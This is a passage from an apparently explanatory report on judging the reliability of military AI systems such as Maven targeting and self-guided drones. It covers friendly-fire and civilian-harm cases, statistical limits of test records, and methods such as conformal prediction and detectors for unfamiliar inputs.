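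Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg. Maven can now flag inconsistencies in the intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. It still cannot correct the official databases, so a wrong entry stays until a person changes it. Each improvement makes the February record less useful for judging the current version.

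The military may also replace the language model. After a contract dispute with Anthropic, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months, and the Pentagon cleared other suppliers' models for its most secret networks. Pentagon policy also calls for adopting new models within 30 days of their release, a shorter period than the Iran campaign. Even a complete record of Claude's errors in that campaign would be little help in predicting its successor's errors.

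### Three F-15s over Kuwait

On 1 March, the second day of the war, friendly fire brought down three US F-15 fighters over Kuwait. Nobody died. Both governments acknowledged the friendly fire, but early accounts differed on who had fired. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) describes a general belief that a Kuwaiti Patriot battery was responsible, while anonymous sources told the Wall Street Journal that it was a Kuwaiti F/A-18.

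Despite its title, the article contains no evidence that AI was involved. If the F/A-18 fired, the incident belongs to the record of crewed fighters, which an uncrewed jet would have to beat. If a Patriot fired, the closest precedents are the 2003 shootdowns, which involved conventional software.

A shared cause, such as wrong codes, a fault in the shooter's equipment, or a crew that never sent the query, is much more likely than three separate faults. If each F-15 had an independent 1 per cent chance of an identification fault, all three would fail together only one time in a million. But people, old software and new software can all produce a shared cause, so the number of aircraft is only a small clue to what went wrong.

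How reliable AI appears in combat depends on how analysts classify such cases. Counting every accident in an "AI war" as an AI failure makes the technology look worse than it is. But analysts who blame people whenever a person approved the shot will find hardly any AI failures, because US commanders approve nearly everything Maven proposes before it becomes a strike.

### Drones that finish the attack themselves

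The pilot of a small attack drone usually steers it by watching video from its camera over a radio link. Jamming can break the link, and so can a hill or a building as the drone descends, so the pilot may lose control in the last seconds. With terminal guidance, the pilot selects a target on the screen and software keeps the drone pointed at it. With automatic target recognition, the software also finds the target. Terminal guidance typically fails when the lock slips to something nearby, but recognition software can attack an object that no person chose.

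By September 2026, AI was helping drones and missiles to navigate, recognise targets and correct their course under jamming, but could not yet fully replace the operator, according to UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* ("Without GPS and constant communication"). Matviyuk, a Ukrainian developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting "allows us to capture less than half of the targets", because they are camouflaged. The remark came without a number of flights or a comparable figure for human pilots. Developers know their products well but have commercial reasons to favour one method over another.

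Finding a target is also only one step towards hitting it. Suppose 100 drones are each sent against a target, and 45 recognise their targets and 36 hit them. The maker can truthfully advertise an 80 per cent hit rate by counting only the recognised targets, but the unit that sent out the 100 drones gets 36 hits. A piloted drone that hits 40 times in 100 would be the better weapon.

Jamming can distort a comparison between self-guided and piloted drones even when everyone counts honestly. Units sensibly send self-guided drones where jamming is worst and use piloted ones where there is less of it. In the invented figures below, each type flies 100 attacks.

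| Drone | Hits in light jamming | Hits in heavy jamming | Total hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-guided | 6 of 10 | 36 of 90 | 42 of 100 |
| Piloted | 45 of 90 | 1 of 10 | 46 of 100 |

The self-guided drone does better in light jamming (60 per cent against 50) and far better in heavy jamming (40 per cent against 10), yet its overall rate is lower. A manufacturer could also make a self-guided drone look better than it is by comparing its own trials on a clear range with the average for piloted drones at the front. A piloted drone steered through an optical fibre would be a more demanding comparison than a radio-controlled one, because radio jamming does not affect it.

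The rates also change with the weather and enemy countermeasures. Maven's older figures suggest that recognition software can lose half its accuracy in poor visibility. An enemy who finds that jamming no longer stops a drone has more reason to invest in nets, smoke and decoys. A hit rate measured in spring may therefore be out of date by autumn, even if the software has not changed.

Russia is developing such weapons too. It struck Kyiv on 2 December with autonomously guided drones, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, and some Russian designs can find, select and strike a target without an operator. Analysts also believe Russia has been sending jet-powered drones by day, when they are less effective, to train and calibrate autonomous systems. If they are right, the success rate of those attacks understates how well the next version will perform, because Russia was also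 using them to collect data.

### Why these records mislead

Maven's recognition software has been in use in Iraq and Syria since December 2017, but the number of US strikes it has assisted there remains classified, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026). Shabibi's analysis of Somalia, where US forces introduced the software in the same month, finds no evidence that it reduced civilian harm, and harm increased, according to its title. Without the number of assisted strikes, nobody can tell whether the software caused the increase or was just introduced at the same time.

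A correct detection can also lead to a mistaken attack. In 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that US personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two of the three men in the vehicle. The survivor, Barakat, lost an arm and said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. A test of recognition software would have counted this detection as correct because there was a vehicle.

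The people who publish figures usually have a stake in the results. Stanley's office oversees Maven, and Palantir sells it. They chose which numbers to announce, though those numbers may well be accurate. There is also no control group, because all US combatant commands now use Maven and earlier wars had different enemies, weapons and rules.

Many failures go unrecorded. Nobody records a launcher that the software never flagged, and a drone that loses its target and crashes in the woods looks much like one that the enemy jammed. The Minab strike became known because it killed scores of children in a town. A missile that mistakenly destroyed an empty warehouse might be recorded as having hit its target.

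Human-run targeting had the same problem. The New York Times obtained the US military's confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties in the Middle East since 2014, which showed deeply flawed intelligence and rushed targeting. In one case, an object in the video turned out to have been a child. Any judgement that AI has made targeting worse has to use this record of human error as its baseline.

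### A combat record worth having

A useful record would start with every recommendation, including those that people rejected. For each one, it would give the software version, the weather, any jamming, the age of the intelligence, and how long a person spent on the decision. Someone outside the unit would then establish what the weapon had hit. A random sample of 400 of the 13,000 targets would be enough to measure an error rate of about 5 per cent to within roughly two percentage points.

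Overrides become informative when the record also shows which recommendations were wrong. Suppose that reviewers reject 20 of 1,000 recommendations, all correctly, and an audit finds that 49 of the 980 they approved were also wrong. The reviewers caught 20 of the software's 69 errors, or 29 per cent. They could also take the forecasting test proposed earlier by marking, before the audit, the approved targets they felt least sure about.

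The United States does not publish such a record for Maven, and it is unclear whether any armed force publishes one for a comparable system. According to the Foreign Policy In Focus commentary, no US rule requires an independent audit or a public accounting after grave civilian harm. Some secrecy is justified, but a government could show the full record to auditors with security clearances and release broad totals after a delay.

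Commanders may know more than the public does, because they can use secret records to make decisions. But Kane and Chaudhry argue that the Pentagon has not expanded its staff and facilities for evaluating AI to match the number of models it now allows. It also has fewer specialists in civilian harm to find out which targets were mistakes.

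## How much a test record can prove

Even a complete combat record would prove little if it covered only a few dozen uses. A system with quite a high failure rate can get through a short run without failing, and rarer failures take more trials to rule out. Showing that a new system fails less often than the crew it replaces can take thousands of trials of each.

### What a clean record rules out

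If a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Testers can put a 95 per cent upper bound on p by finding the failure rate at which such a run would happen only 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For more than a few trials this is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

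After twenty clean trials, meaning trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 13.9 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 clean trials, and a single failure raises the number of trials needed by more than half.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
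| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The bound means that a worse system would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. It does not mean that this system has a 95 per cent chance of being this good. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a rule that is easier to use. Someone who starts with no opinion of a system and sees it run for some period without failing should give it an even chance of running that long again without failing. After 20 clean trials, the chance that the next 20 are also clean is about 51 per cent, and the chance that the next 200 are is under 10 per cent.

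A clean record also doesn't show operators how the system fails. The crew using engagement mode A could learn from the mode's 20 errors that it makes mistakes with low-flying helicopters. A crew that has never seen an error may have a better system but doesn't know what to watch for.

When a record includes failures, testers need both a lower and an upper limit on the failure rate. Patriot's two friendly-fire hits in 11 engagements gave a range of about 2 to 52 per cent. If the true rate were 2.3 per cent, there would be only a 2.5 per cent chance of two or more hits, and if it were 51.8 per cent, there would be the same chance of two or fewer. By the same method, the best DASH-3 planning tool's score of 97 per cent would mean a failure rate between 0.1 and 17 per cent if judges had marked 30 plans, but between 1.4 and 5.6 per cent if they had marked 300.

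### Comparing the new system with the old

A force that wants to replace a crew needs to know whether the new system fails less often than the crew. If their failure rates are p₁ and p₂, the crew and the system each need about (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² trials. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference where there is none to 5 per cent. The 0.84 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, known as its power.

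If the crew fails 2 per cent of the time and the new system 1 per cent, the formula gives about 2,300 trials of each. Even then, one such test in five would fail to detect the improvement. With 200 trials of each, the new system would have at least as many failures as the crew about a quarter of the time. If testers already knew that the crew's rate was exactly 2 per cent, they would need about 1,300 trials of the new system and none of the crew.

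The formula requires so many trials because it divides by the square of the difference between the two failure rates. Distinguishing a new system that failed 1 per cent of the time from a crew that failed 10 per cent of the time would take only about 100 trials of each. Trials of a few hundred uses can therefore confirm a large improvement, but not a small one in equipment that already works well.

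### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers met the same limit in civil aviation, where the usual requirement is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The system would run for an average of ten billion hours, or more than 1.1 million years, before failing. Ten thousand copies running at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

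Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, then considered two ways around the problem. The first is to correct each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first correction to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 corrections, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

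The other way is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than they would have if the versions had failed independently. In the earlier example of a drone fleet split between two programs, the 1-in-10,000 chance of losing every drone also depends on independent failures, so it is a best case.

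Littlewood and Strigini reached similar conclusions in 1993. After 40 failures in tests of a command-and-control system, the program had run for a total of 22 times its estimated mean time to failure. After 130 failures, the total was 70 times. Later corrections improved reliability less because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

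Few military replacements need aviation's level of reliability. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because sophisticated equipment protects its users from the enemy even though it is more likely than simple equipment to fail by itself. Some military systems also accumulate trials quickly. If ten air-defence batteries each classify 1,000 tracks a day, 300 days without an error would put the error rate below one in a million, but somebody would have to establish what all three million tracks really were to confirm that there were no errors.

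The limit therefore differs from system to system. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reject the fixed numerical ceiling that others had read into their earlier work. They add that cheap computing now makes very long simulated tests feasible, but shifts the doubt to whether the test equipment is correct. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, written at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but probably not practical in every case.

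### Adding evidence from before the trial

Testers usually know something about a system before they test it. They may have inspected its design, checked its safety monitor or seen its developer's earlier products. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with test results by starting from a prior, an estimate of how likely each possible failure rate is before testing. But few people could justify a complete prior, and any curve they choose for convenience adds assumptions that can determine the result when failures are rare.

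Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only a belief that can be defended, such as 90 per cent confidence that the system meets its design target (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*). The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that belief supports the claim least.

For example, suppose the target is a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000, the claim is that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, and the starting belief is a 90 per cent probability that the system meets the target. In the worst case, the failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 if the system meets the target and exactly 1 in 1,000 if it doesn't. Of all the systems that break the claim, one with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 is the most likely to pass every test. After n trials without a failure, confidence in the claim is 0.9 × 0.9999^n /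 (0.9 × 0.9999^n + 0.1 × 0.999^n), which reaches 95 per cent at 830 trials. That number depends heavily on the starting belief.

| Confidence before testing that the target is met | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

In Zhao and colleagues' example, an assessor with strong initial confidence needs 69 million miles without a death to show that driverless cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. An assessor with weak confidence needs 476 million, and the standard calculation gives 275 million. The method requires more evidence once failures occur. For a stricter claim, and after one death, it requires 3.9 billion miles even with strong initial confidence, compared with 1.15 billion under a common prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely.

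Conservative inference prevents an assessor from assuming more than the stated belief, but it does not show whether that belief is justified. An assessor who is 95 per cent confident before testing would need no trials. One way to check the belief is to look at the developer's history. Littlewood and Strigini do this by applying Laplace's rule of succession, introduced earlier, to a development method's past projects. Under this rule, eight successes in eight projects similar to the new one would support starting with 90 per cent confidence. Few developers of learned military software can yet have such a history.

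Experience with the old system can also provide prior evidence about its replacement. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) considers an assessor who is 99 per cent sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands and 90 per cent sure that the replacement is no worse. Before testing, the most cautious estimate of the replacement's failure rate is 11 per cent, because the replacement might always fail if either belief is wrong. Ten tests without a failure reduce the estimate to 0.5 per cent, and 1,000 reduce it to just above 0.1 per cent. More tests cannot bring it below 0.1 per cent, because the assessor has not claimed that the old system is any better than that. These figures are expected values, which are much easier to lower than 95 per cent bounds.

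Littlewood and colleagues also warn that using beliefs about the old system directly as the prior for the new one is too optimistic, even when the new system is certainly no worse. In one of their examples, the cautious estimate after 100,000 demands without a failure is 2.6 failures per 100,000 demands, whereas reusing the old prior would give 0.9. The improvement may have removed only the faults that tests would have exposed immediately, so the new system could pass the tests and still fail often enough to matter.

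### Assumptions that fail in war

All the bounds so far assume that trials are independent, but fog, a jammer or a misaligned radar can affect every use for hours. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with two parameters: the overall failure rate and the chance that one failure follows another. If that chance is 90 per cent, failures come in long runs with long gaps between them. A system that fails 13.9 per cent of the time would then pass 20 consecutive trials 63 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent if the trials were independent. The upper bound on the failure rate after 20 clean trials would rise from 13.9 to about 53 per cent. Twenty intercepts on one clear afternoon are therefore much weaker evidence than 20 spread over a year.

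According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), repeating similar tests without a failure can even reduce a cautious assessor's confidence, unless the software might be free of faults. Even very good software should eventually fail if it has any faults. If it never does, the better explanation may be that every test is in effect the same test. A flight-control monitor with a few lines of code could plausibly be fault-free, but hardly anyone would say that of a large image-recognition model.

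Trial conditions also seldom match those of war. If a classifier fails on 1 per cent of tracks in clear weather and 10 per cent in fog, a test with one-tenth of its tracks in fog will show a failure rate of 1.9 per cent. In a campaign with half the tracks in fog, the rate will be 5.5 per cent. Testers can correct for the change if they have measured the failure rate in each condition separately and know how common each condition will be. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody could yet measure how demanding an environment was for software, so the failure rate in one environment could not be used to predict the rate in another.

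*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) shows how much of a record may carry over to new conditions in a favourable case. In its example, a driverless car has operated without failure in winter and will now operate in summer, and the assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous. 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios then count for about as much as 120 summer ones. A force going from exercises to war can seldom claim that the new conditions are no worse, so it should expect less of its exercise record to carry over.

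The bounds also assume that situations arise at random, whereas an enemy chooses them. Suppose that one decoy design in 1,000 fools a classifier. An opponent who tries 1,000 designs at random and can see the results has a 63 per cent chance of finding one that works, and can then use it every time. The classifier's failure rate against that opponent could approach 100 per cent and still be consistent with the test results. Testers who try to deceive the system during a trial can reveal such weaknesses, but their success rate depends on their skill, so it does not predict how often another opponent would succeed.

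### When an update changes the system

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that new models, retraining and links to new tools can invalidate earlier evidence. Retraining may change the response to any input, whereas a one-line correction may leave nearly all behaviour unchanged. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to the harm a bad correction can do. In some large programs, corrections eventually become as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

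If a force can run 100 live trials a month and receives a new software version every month, it can never show from one version's trials alone that the version's failure rate is below about 3 per cent, however good the software becomes.

After a failure, developers may want to fix the fault and start counting again from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites earlier work by Bev Littlewood and David Wright, who found it more cautious to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the fix changed nothing. With the simple bound used here, whether that is stricter depends on when the failure occurred. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, a fresh start needs 2,995 clean trials, while a record with one failure needs 4,742 trials in total. Keeping the record therefore means 4,242 more trials if the failure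 came on trial 500, but only 2,242 more if it came on trial 2,500, which is fewer than a fresh start would need.

The earlier record can help if there is good reason to think that the new version is no worse. In Zhao and colleagues' driverless-car example, the old version has completed the 69 million miles it needed. The new version needs no further miles if it is certainly no worse, about 19 million if the assessor is 99 per cent sure of that, and about 170 million if the assessor is 80 per cent sure. The last figure is far more than the old version needed because the assessor started with 90 per cent confidence that the old version met a very strict target, but has only a weaker assurance that the new one is at least as good. A supplier's general statement that an update is an improvement may therefore be worth little.

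Regression testing, the rerunning of old test cases described earlier, can restore more. A force that has 30,000 recorded tracks and knows what each one was can quickly run a new classifier on all of them. If the classifier makes no errors, the force gets the same bound of 1 in 10,000 as it would from 30,000 new tracks. This works only if the recordings still resemble current conditions and the developers have not used them to correct the software, since adjusting a model until it passes turns the test into training material. The force therefore needs to keep some recordings secret from the supplier.

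Replay works less well for a system whose actions affect what happens next. If a new version of an uncrewed jet's software turns left where the old one turned right, the rest of the recording no longer applies. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a related difficulty with safety monitors. If a monitor makes a car brake and no crash follows, someone still has to work out whether the car would have crashed without braking. An air-defence force likewise has to work out what each object it shoots down over the sea would have done otherwise.

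The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) recommends continuous testing that extends into training and operations. It notes that people learn a great deal about a system's performance after formal testing ends. Continuous testing would give each new version a record sooner, but crews would be using that version while its record was still short.

### Getting more from each live trial

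Live trials are expensive, and DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, accepts in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that testing every combat scenario live is not feasible. It recommends designed experiments, in which testers plan combinations of conditions in advance so that they can answer several questions with each trial.

Suppose testers want to know how darkness, jamming, decoys and low altitude affect a system. They could run 16 trials in easy conditions and 16 more with each difficulty on its own, or 80 in all. Or they could run each of the 16 possible combinations twice, for 32 trials. These would still include 16 trials with jamming and 16 without, and the same for the other three conditions. They could also show that jamming matters only at low altitude, which testers would miss if they changed one condition at a time.

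This design is especially useful for assessing predictability because it can show which conditions failures occur in, as well as how many there are. Suppose the system failed four times, and all four failures were among the eight trials with both jamming and low altitude. The odds against this happening by chance for that particular pair of conditions are about 500 to 1. However, testers could have noticed a similar pattern in any of 24 such groups, which reduces the odds to about 20 to 1. A few more trials with jamming at low altitude would settle whether the pattern is real. No design can prove great reliability with only 32 trials, because even if the system never failed, its true failure rate under the conditions tested could still be 9 per cent.

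Testers also need fewer trials if they give both systems the same cases. If a crew errs on 2 per cent of recorded tracks and the new classifier errs on half of those tracks and no others, about 800 shared tracks are enough to detect the difference, compared with 2,300 separate tracks for each. This advantage disappears if the two make unrelated errors. Shared cases also show whether the classifier fails on tracks that the crew got right, which a comparison of two error rates cannot show.

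A sequential test lets testers stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose again that a crew fails exactly 2 per cent of the time and testers want to know whether a new system's rate is 1 per cent. They keep a score that rises by 0.010 (the logarithm of 0.99/0.98) after each success and falls by 0.693 (the logarithm of 2) after each failure. They accept the system if the score reaches 3.47 and reject it if it falls to −1.58. They would therefore reject the system after three failures in the first 51 trials, or accept it if the first 342 trials were all successes.

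These limits keep the risk of accepting a system no better than the crew to about 2.5 per cent, and the risk of rejecting one whose rate is 1 per cent to below 20 per cent. On average, the test would take about 850 trials if the new system's rate were 1 per cent and about 430 if it were 2 per cent, compared with 1,300 for a test of fixed length. Testers have to set the limits beforehand. If they instead check an ordinary test at five points and stop as soon as the difference looks significant, the risk of finding a difference where none exists rises from 5 to about 14 per cent.

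### The incumbent as a yardstick

An existing system's long record is a fair standard for judging its replacement if both do the same job in the same conditions, and if people have counted failures in the same way. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of a nuclear plant that replaces one purpose-built protection system with another. If the old system had failed 2,000 times in 100,000 uses, testers would know its failure rate was 2 per cent, to within a tenth of a percentage point, and could use all their trials to test the new one.

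Military replacements often do a different job from the equipment they replace. Littlewood and Strigini use the example of a new alarm system, whose effect on safety depends on its false alarms, its missed alarms, its display and its operators' training. They conclude that the risk is fairly easy to assess only if the new alarm behaves almost exactly like the old one. If an automatic engagement mode can handle more missiles than any crew could, there is no record of crews handling the largest raids to compare it with, because they could never take on that task.

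A long record can also be misleading. If a crew errs 2 per cent of the time but reports only half its errors, its official error rate is 1 per cent. A new system that errs 1.5 per cent of the time and automatically logs every error will look worse than the crew, although it errs less often. Salako and Muhammad show that when a record does not distinguish false alarms from missed dangers, even an assessor who tries to use it cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. For example, an air-defence crew's logbook might list 20 wrong identifications without recording how many were airliners labelled hostile and how many were attackers labelled friendly.

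For rare events, existing crews may have almost no record. The 11 Patriot engagements are too few to show whether crews hit friendly aircraft 5 per cent of the time or 40 per cent. It would be unreasonable to reject a new system for failing to prove an error rate of 1 in 1,000 when nobody has shown that crews achieve 1 in 20. But the lack of data on crews does not make the new system safer. A force can have crews and software classify the same tracks for several months, with only the crews' decisions taking effect. This would measure how both perform on routine traffic, but their performance in a major attack would remain uncertain.

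## Technical methods for finding where a system will fail

A test record mainly shows how often a system fails, but operators also want to know which particular outputs to doubt. Engineers have several methods that can help. Most search for failures before the system enters service or attach a warning to each output. Runtime assurance instead limits what the system can do, without predicting its behaviour.

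### Sampling the operating envelope

A system's operating envelope is the set of conditions in which testers have shown that it works and commanders may use it. For an autonomous boat, these conditions might include wave height, visibility, traffic and the quality of the satellite link. Engineers divide each condition into levels, such as five bands of visibility, and choose combinations to test. Ten conditions with five levels each give about 9.8 million combinations (5¹⁰), too many to test them all.

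One way to limit the number of trials is to test every pair of levels at least once. There are 1,125 such pairs, but each trial sets all ten conditions and so covers 45 pairs, which means fewer than 50 well-chosen trials are enough. The method assumes that every failure can be triggered by a combination of at most two conditions, and that this combination triggers it every time. If jamming at dusk makes the boat collide only half the time, and two trials include that pair, testers have a one-in-four chance of missing the problem.

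Testers can also search for the conditions at which a system starts to fail. If a classifier works at ten kilometres' visibility and fails at two, they can test it at six, then keep halving the range that contains the change. After three trials they know the point of failure to within a kilometre, provided that performance falls steadily as the fog thickens. This assumption is reasonable for a human lookout but riskier for a learned model. According to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), mild changes to the input can sharply degrade the performance of models with high benchmark scores.

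Failures are hardest to find when they depend on a condition that nobody listed. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on language models with between 50 million and 3 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. After training on 15-digit sums, none of the models could add 20-digit numbers, but training on 30-digit sums could produce models that handled 60 digits. A staff that had tested a planning tool on five-page briefings could not tell from those tests whether it would work on a 20-page briefing, and might never have thought to test length.

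The wording of a request is another such condition. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is difficult to prove that AI systems cannot do something because they are sensitive to prompts. Testers can divide visibility into five bands, but they have no comparable scale for the ways an officer might phrase a request.

### Simulation and its errors

Simulation can supply thousands of trials that would be too expensive to run live. Engineers check the simulator's accuracy by repeating live tests in it and comparing the results case by case. They can correct for the average difference, which is the simulator's bias, but the scatter around that average is harder to remove.

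Suppose that in 20 live tests an interceptor misses its target by an average of three metres more than the simulator predicted, and that the differences have a standard deviation of four metres. If the simulator predicts a miss of five metres for a new shot, the best estimate is eight metres, but the actual miss could be as large as about 17. If the warhead works only within ten metres, the prediction is not precise enough to show whether the shot would succeed.

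A simulator can also predict how often a system will fail without predicting which cases it will fail in. Suppose a system fails in four of 20 cases in the simulator and in four different cases of the same 20 in the air. The success rate is 80 per cent both times, so the simulator is a good guide to the system's capability, but it predicted none of the failures in the air. Comparing averages would not reveal this, and the case-by-case results for the X-62A flights are not public.

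Validation covers only the conditions of live tests, and the enemy's equipment is seldom available for them. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* says that rival powers are developing weapons faster than the Pentagon can develop validated, high-fidelity models of them. Recent electronic-warfare programmes for ships had only two threat models that the intelligence services had validated. DOT&E also wants investment in a credible simulated range for autonomous systems, where testers could run the actual software and hardware.

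Commercial firms increasingly rely on digital twins, virtual copies of a product that engineers keep up to date with data from the real one. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), an audit for the US Congress, found that Pentagon test policies for the programmes that account for most weapons spending largely omitted digital twins and repeated testing during development. A digital twin would be particularly useful for a system whose software changes every month, but somebody would still have to check it against live results after each change.

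### Confidence scores

In a calibrated system, about 90 per cent of the labels with a confidence score of 90 per cent are correct. To measure calibration, engineers group labels by score and find the gap in each group between the average score and the share of correct labels. The average of these gaps, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error.

For example, suppose that 800 of 1,000 labels have a score of 95 per cent and 93 per cent of them are right, while the other 200 have a score of 80 per cent and only 60 per cent are right. The expected calibration error is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.056, or 5.6 percentage points. But the gap is 20 points for the doubtful labels, where an operator most needs an accurate score.

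A common repair is temperature scaling. Before a network converts its raw number for each label into a probability, engineers divide all these numbers by a constant chosen using separate examples. With two labels whose raw numbers differ by 3, the network gives the leader a probability of 95 per cent (1/(1 + e⁻³)). Dividing by 2 reduces this to 82 per cent. The repair is easy to apply and often works well, but with two labels it does not change the ranking of cases from most to least certain, so any errors among the software's most confident answers are still among them. This is why Rabanser and colleagues could find better calibration in recent language models without a consistent improvement in telling successes from failures.

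Engineers also tune the constant to a particular set of examples. If those examples came from clear weather, scores in fog may again be far too high, and engineers would need labelled examples from fog to measure by how much.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a list of possible labels and guarantees how often the list includes the correct one. Suppose engineers have 99 labelled aircraft tracks that were not used in training, and want the list to include the correct label 90 per cent of the time. They proceed as follows.

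1. For each of the 99 tracks, they compute a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. A high score marks a poor prediction.
2. They sort the scores and take the one in position (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90. (In general, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of examples and α the permitted rate of misses.) Say that the 90th smallest score is 0.85.
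3. For a new track, the software lists every label whose score would be 0.85 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 15 per cent.

If the classifier gives a new track 70 per cent for "fighter", 20 per cent for "airliner" and 10 per cent for "drone", the list is "fighter or airliner". A list with two such different possibilities is a clear reason to have a person check the track.

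The guarantee follows from ranking the new track's score for its correct label among the 99 old scores. If the new track comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the first 90. Whenever it is, the correct label is on the list. The guarantee holds even if the classifier is bad, but the lists will be longer.

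The 90 per cent is an average over all the sets of 99 tracks that engineers might have collected. For the set they actually have, the true figure typically differs by about three percentage points, and there is a 6 per cent chance that it is below 85 per cent. The 90 per cent is also an average over types of aircraft. If low-flying helicopters make up 4 per cent of tracks, as in the earlier example of engagement mode A, omitting the right label from the list for every helicopter would lower coverage by only four points. Engineers can set a separate threshold for helicopters, but they need at least nine labelled helicopters to guarantee 90 per cent coverage and at least 99 to guarantee 99 per cent.

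Distribution shift invalidates the first step of the argument, that a new track is equally likely to occupy any place in the line. In fog, for example, the score for the correct label tends to be high. If 40 per cent of foggy tracks score above 0.85, the list omits the right label for 40 per cent of them, while the screen still shows an error rate of 10 per cent. Statisticians can partly correct for this by giving more weight to foggy examples in the calibration set, if it has some and they know how common fog will be. They can also loosen the threshold after each miss, but that requires learning the correct label soon afterwards, and an air-defence crew often never learns it. Neither remedy works well against an enemy who changes tactics in response.

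### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Since both kinds of score depend on familiar conditions, engineers add detectors for inputs that differ from the training data. A typical detector compares the network's internal representation of a new image with those of its training images and flags the new image if the distance is large. The system can then refer the case to a person or switch to a cautious mode.

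Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose it flags 95 per cent of unfamiliar tracks and 5 per cent of familiar ones, and that one track in 100 is unfamiliar. Among 10,000 tracks, it correctly flags 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones. About five in six flags are false, so a crew may soon stop checking them.

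The method assumes that inputs unlike the training data will produce measurably different results in the network. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues gave a counterexample in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019). They trained models on small photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how typical an image was. The models then rated pictures of house numbers as more typical than the animals and vehicles. Later detectors handle that case, but testers can only try the unfamiliar images they have thought of, so a high test score is little evidence that a detector will catch the inputs nobody anticipated, which matter most.

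Unfamiliar inputs are also an imperfect guide to where a system will make errors. A classifier may correctly label a truck in a paint scheme absent from its training data, yet mislabel a helicopter of a type that was common in that data. A detector of unfamiliar images also would not have flagged the outdated database entry that, according to press reports, was to blame for the Minab strike.

### Searching for failures as an enemy would

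In adversarial testing, a tester or a program searches for inputs that make the system fail and measures how much effort it takes to find them. The most thorough public demonstration used the board game Go, in which two players place stones and capture groups by surrounding them.

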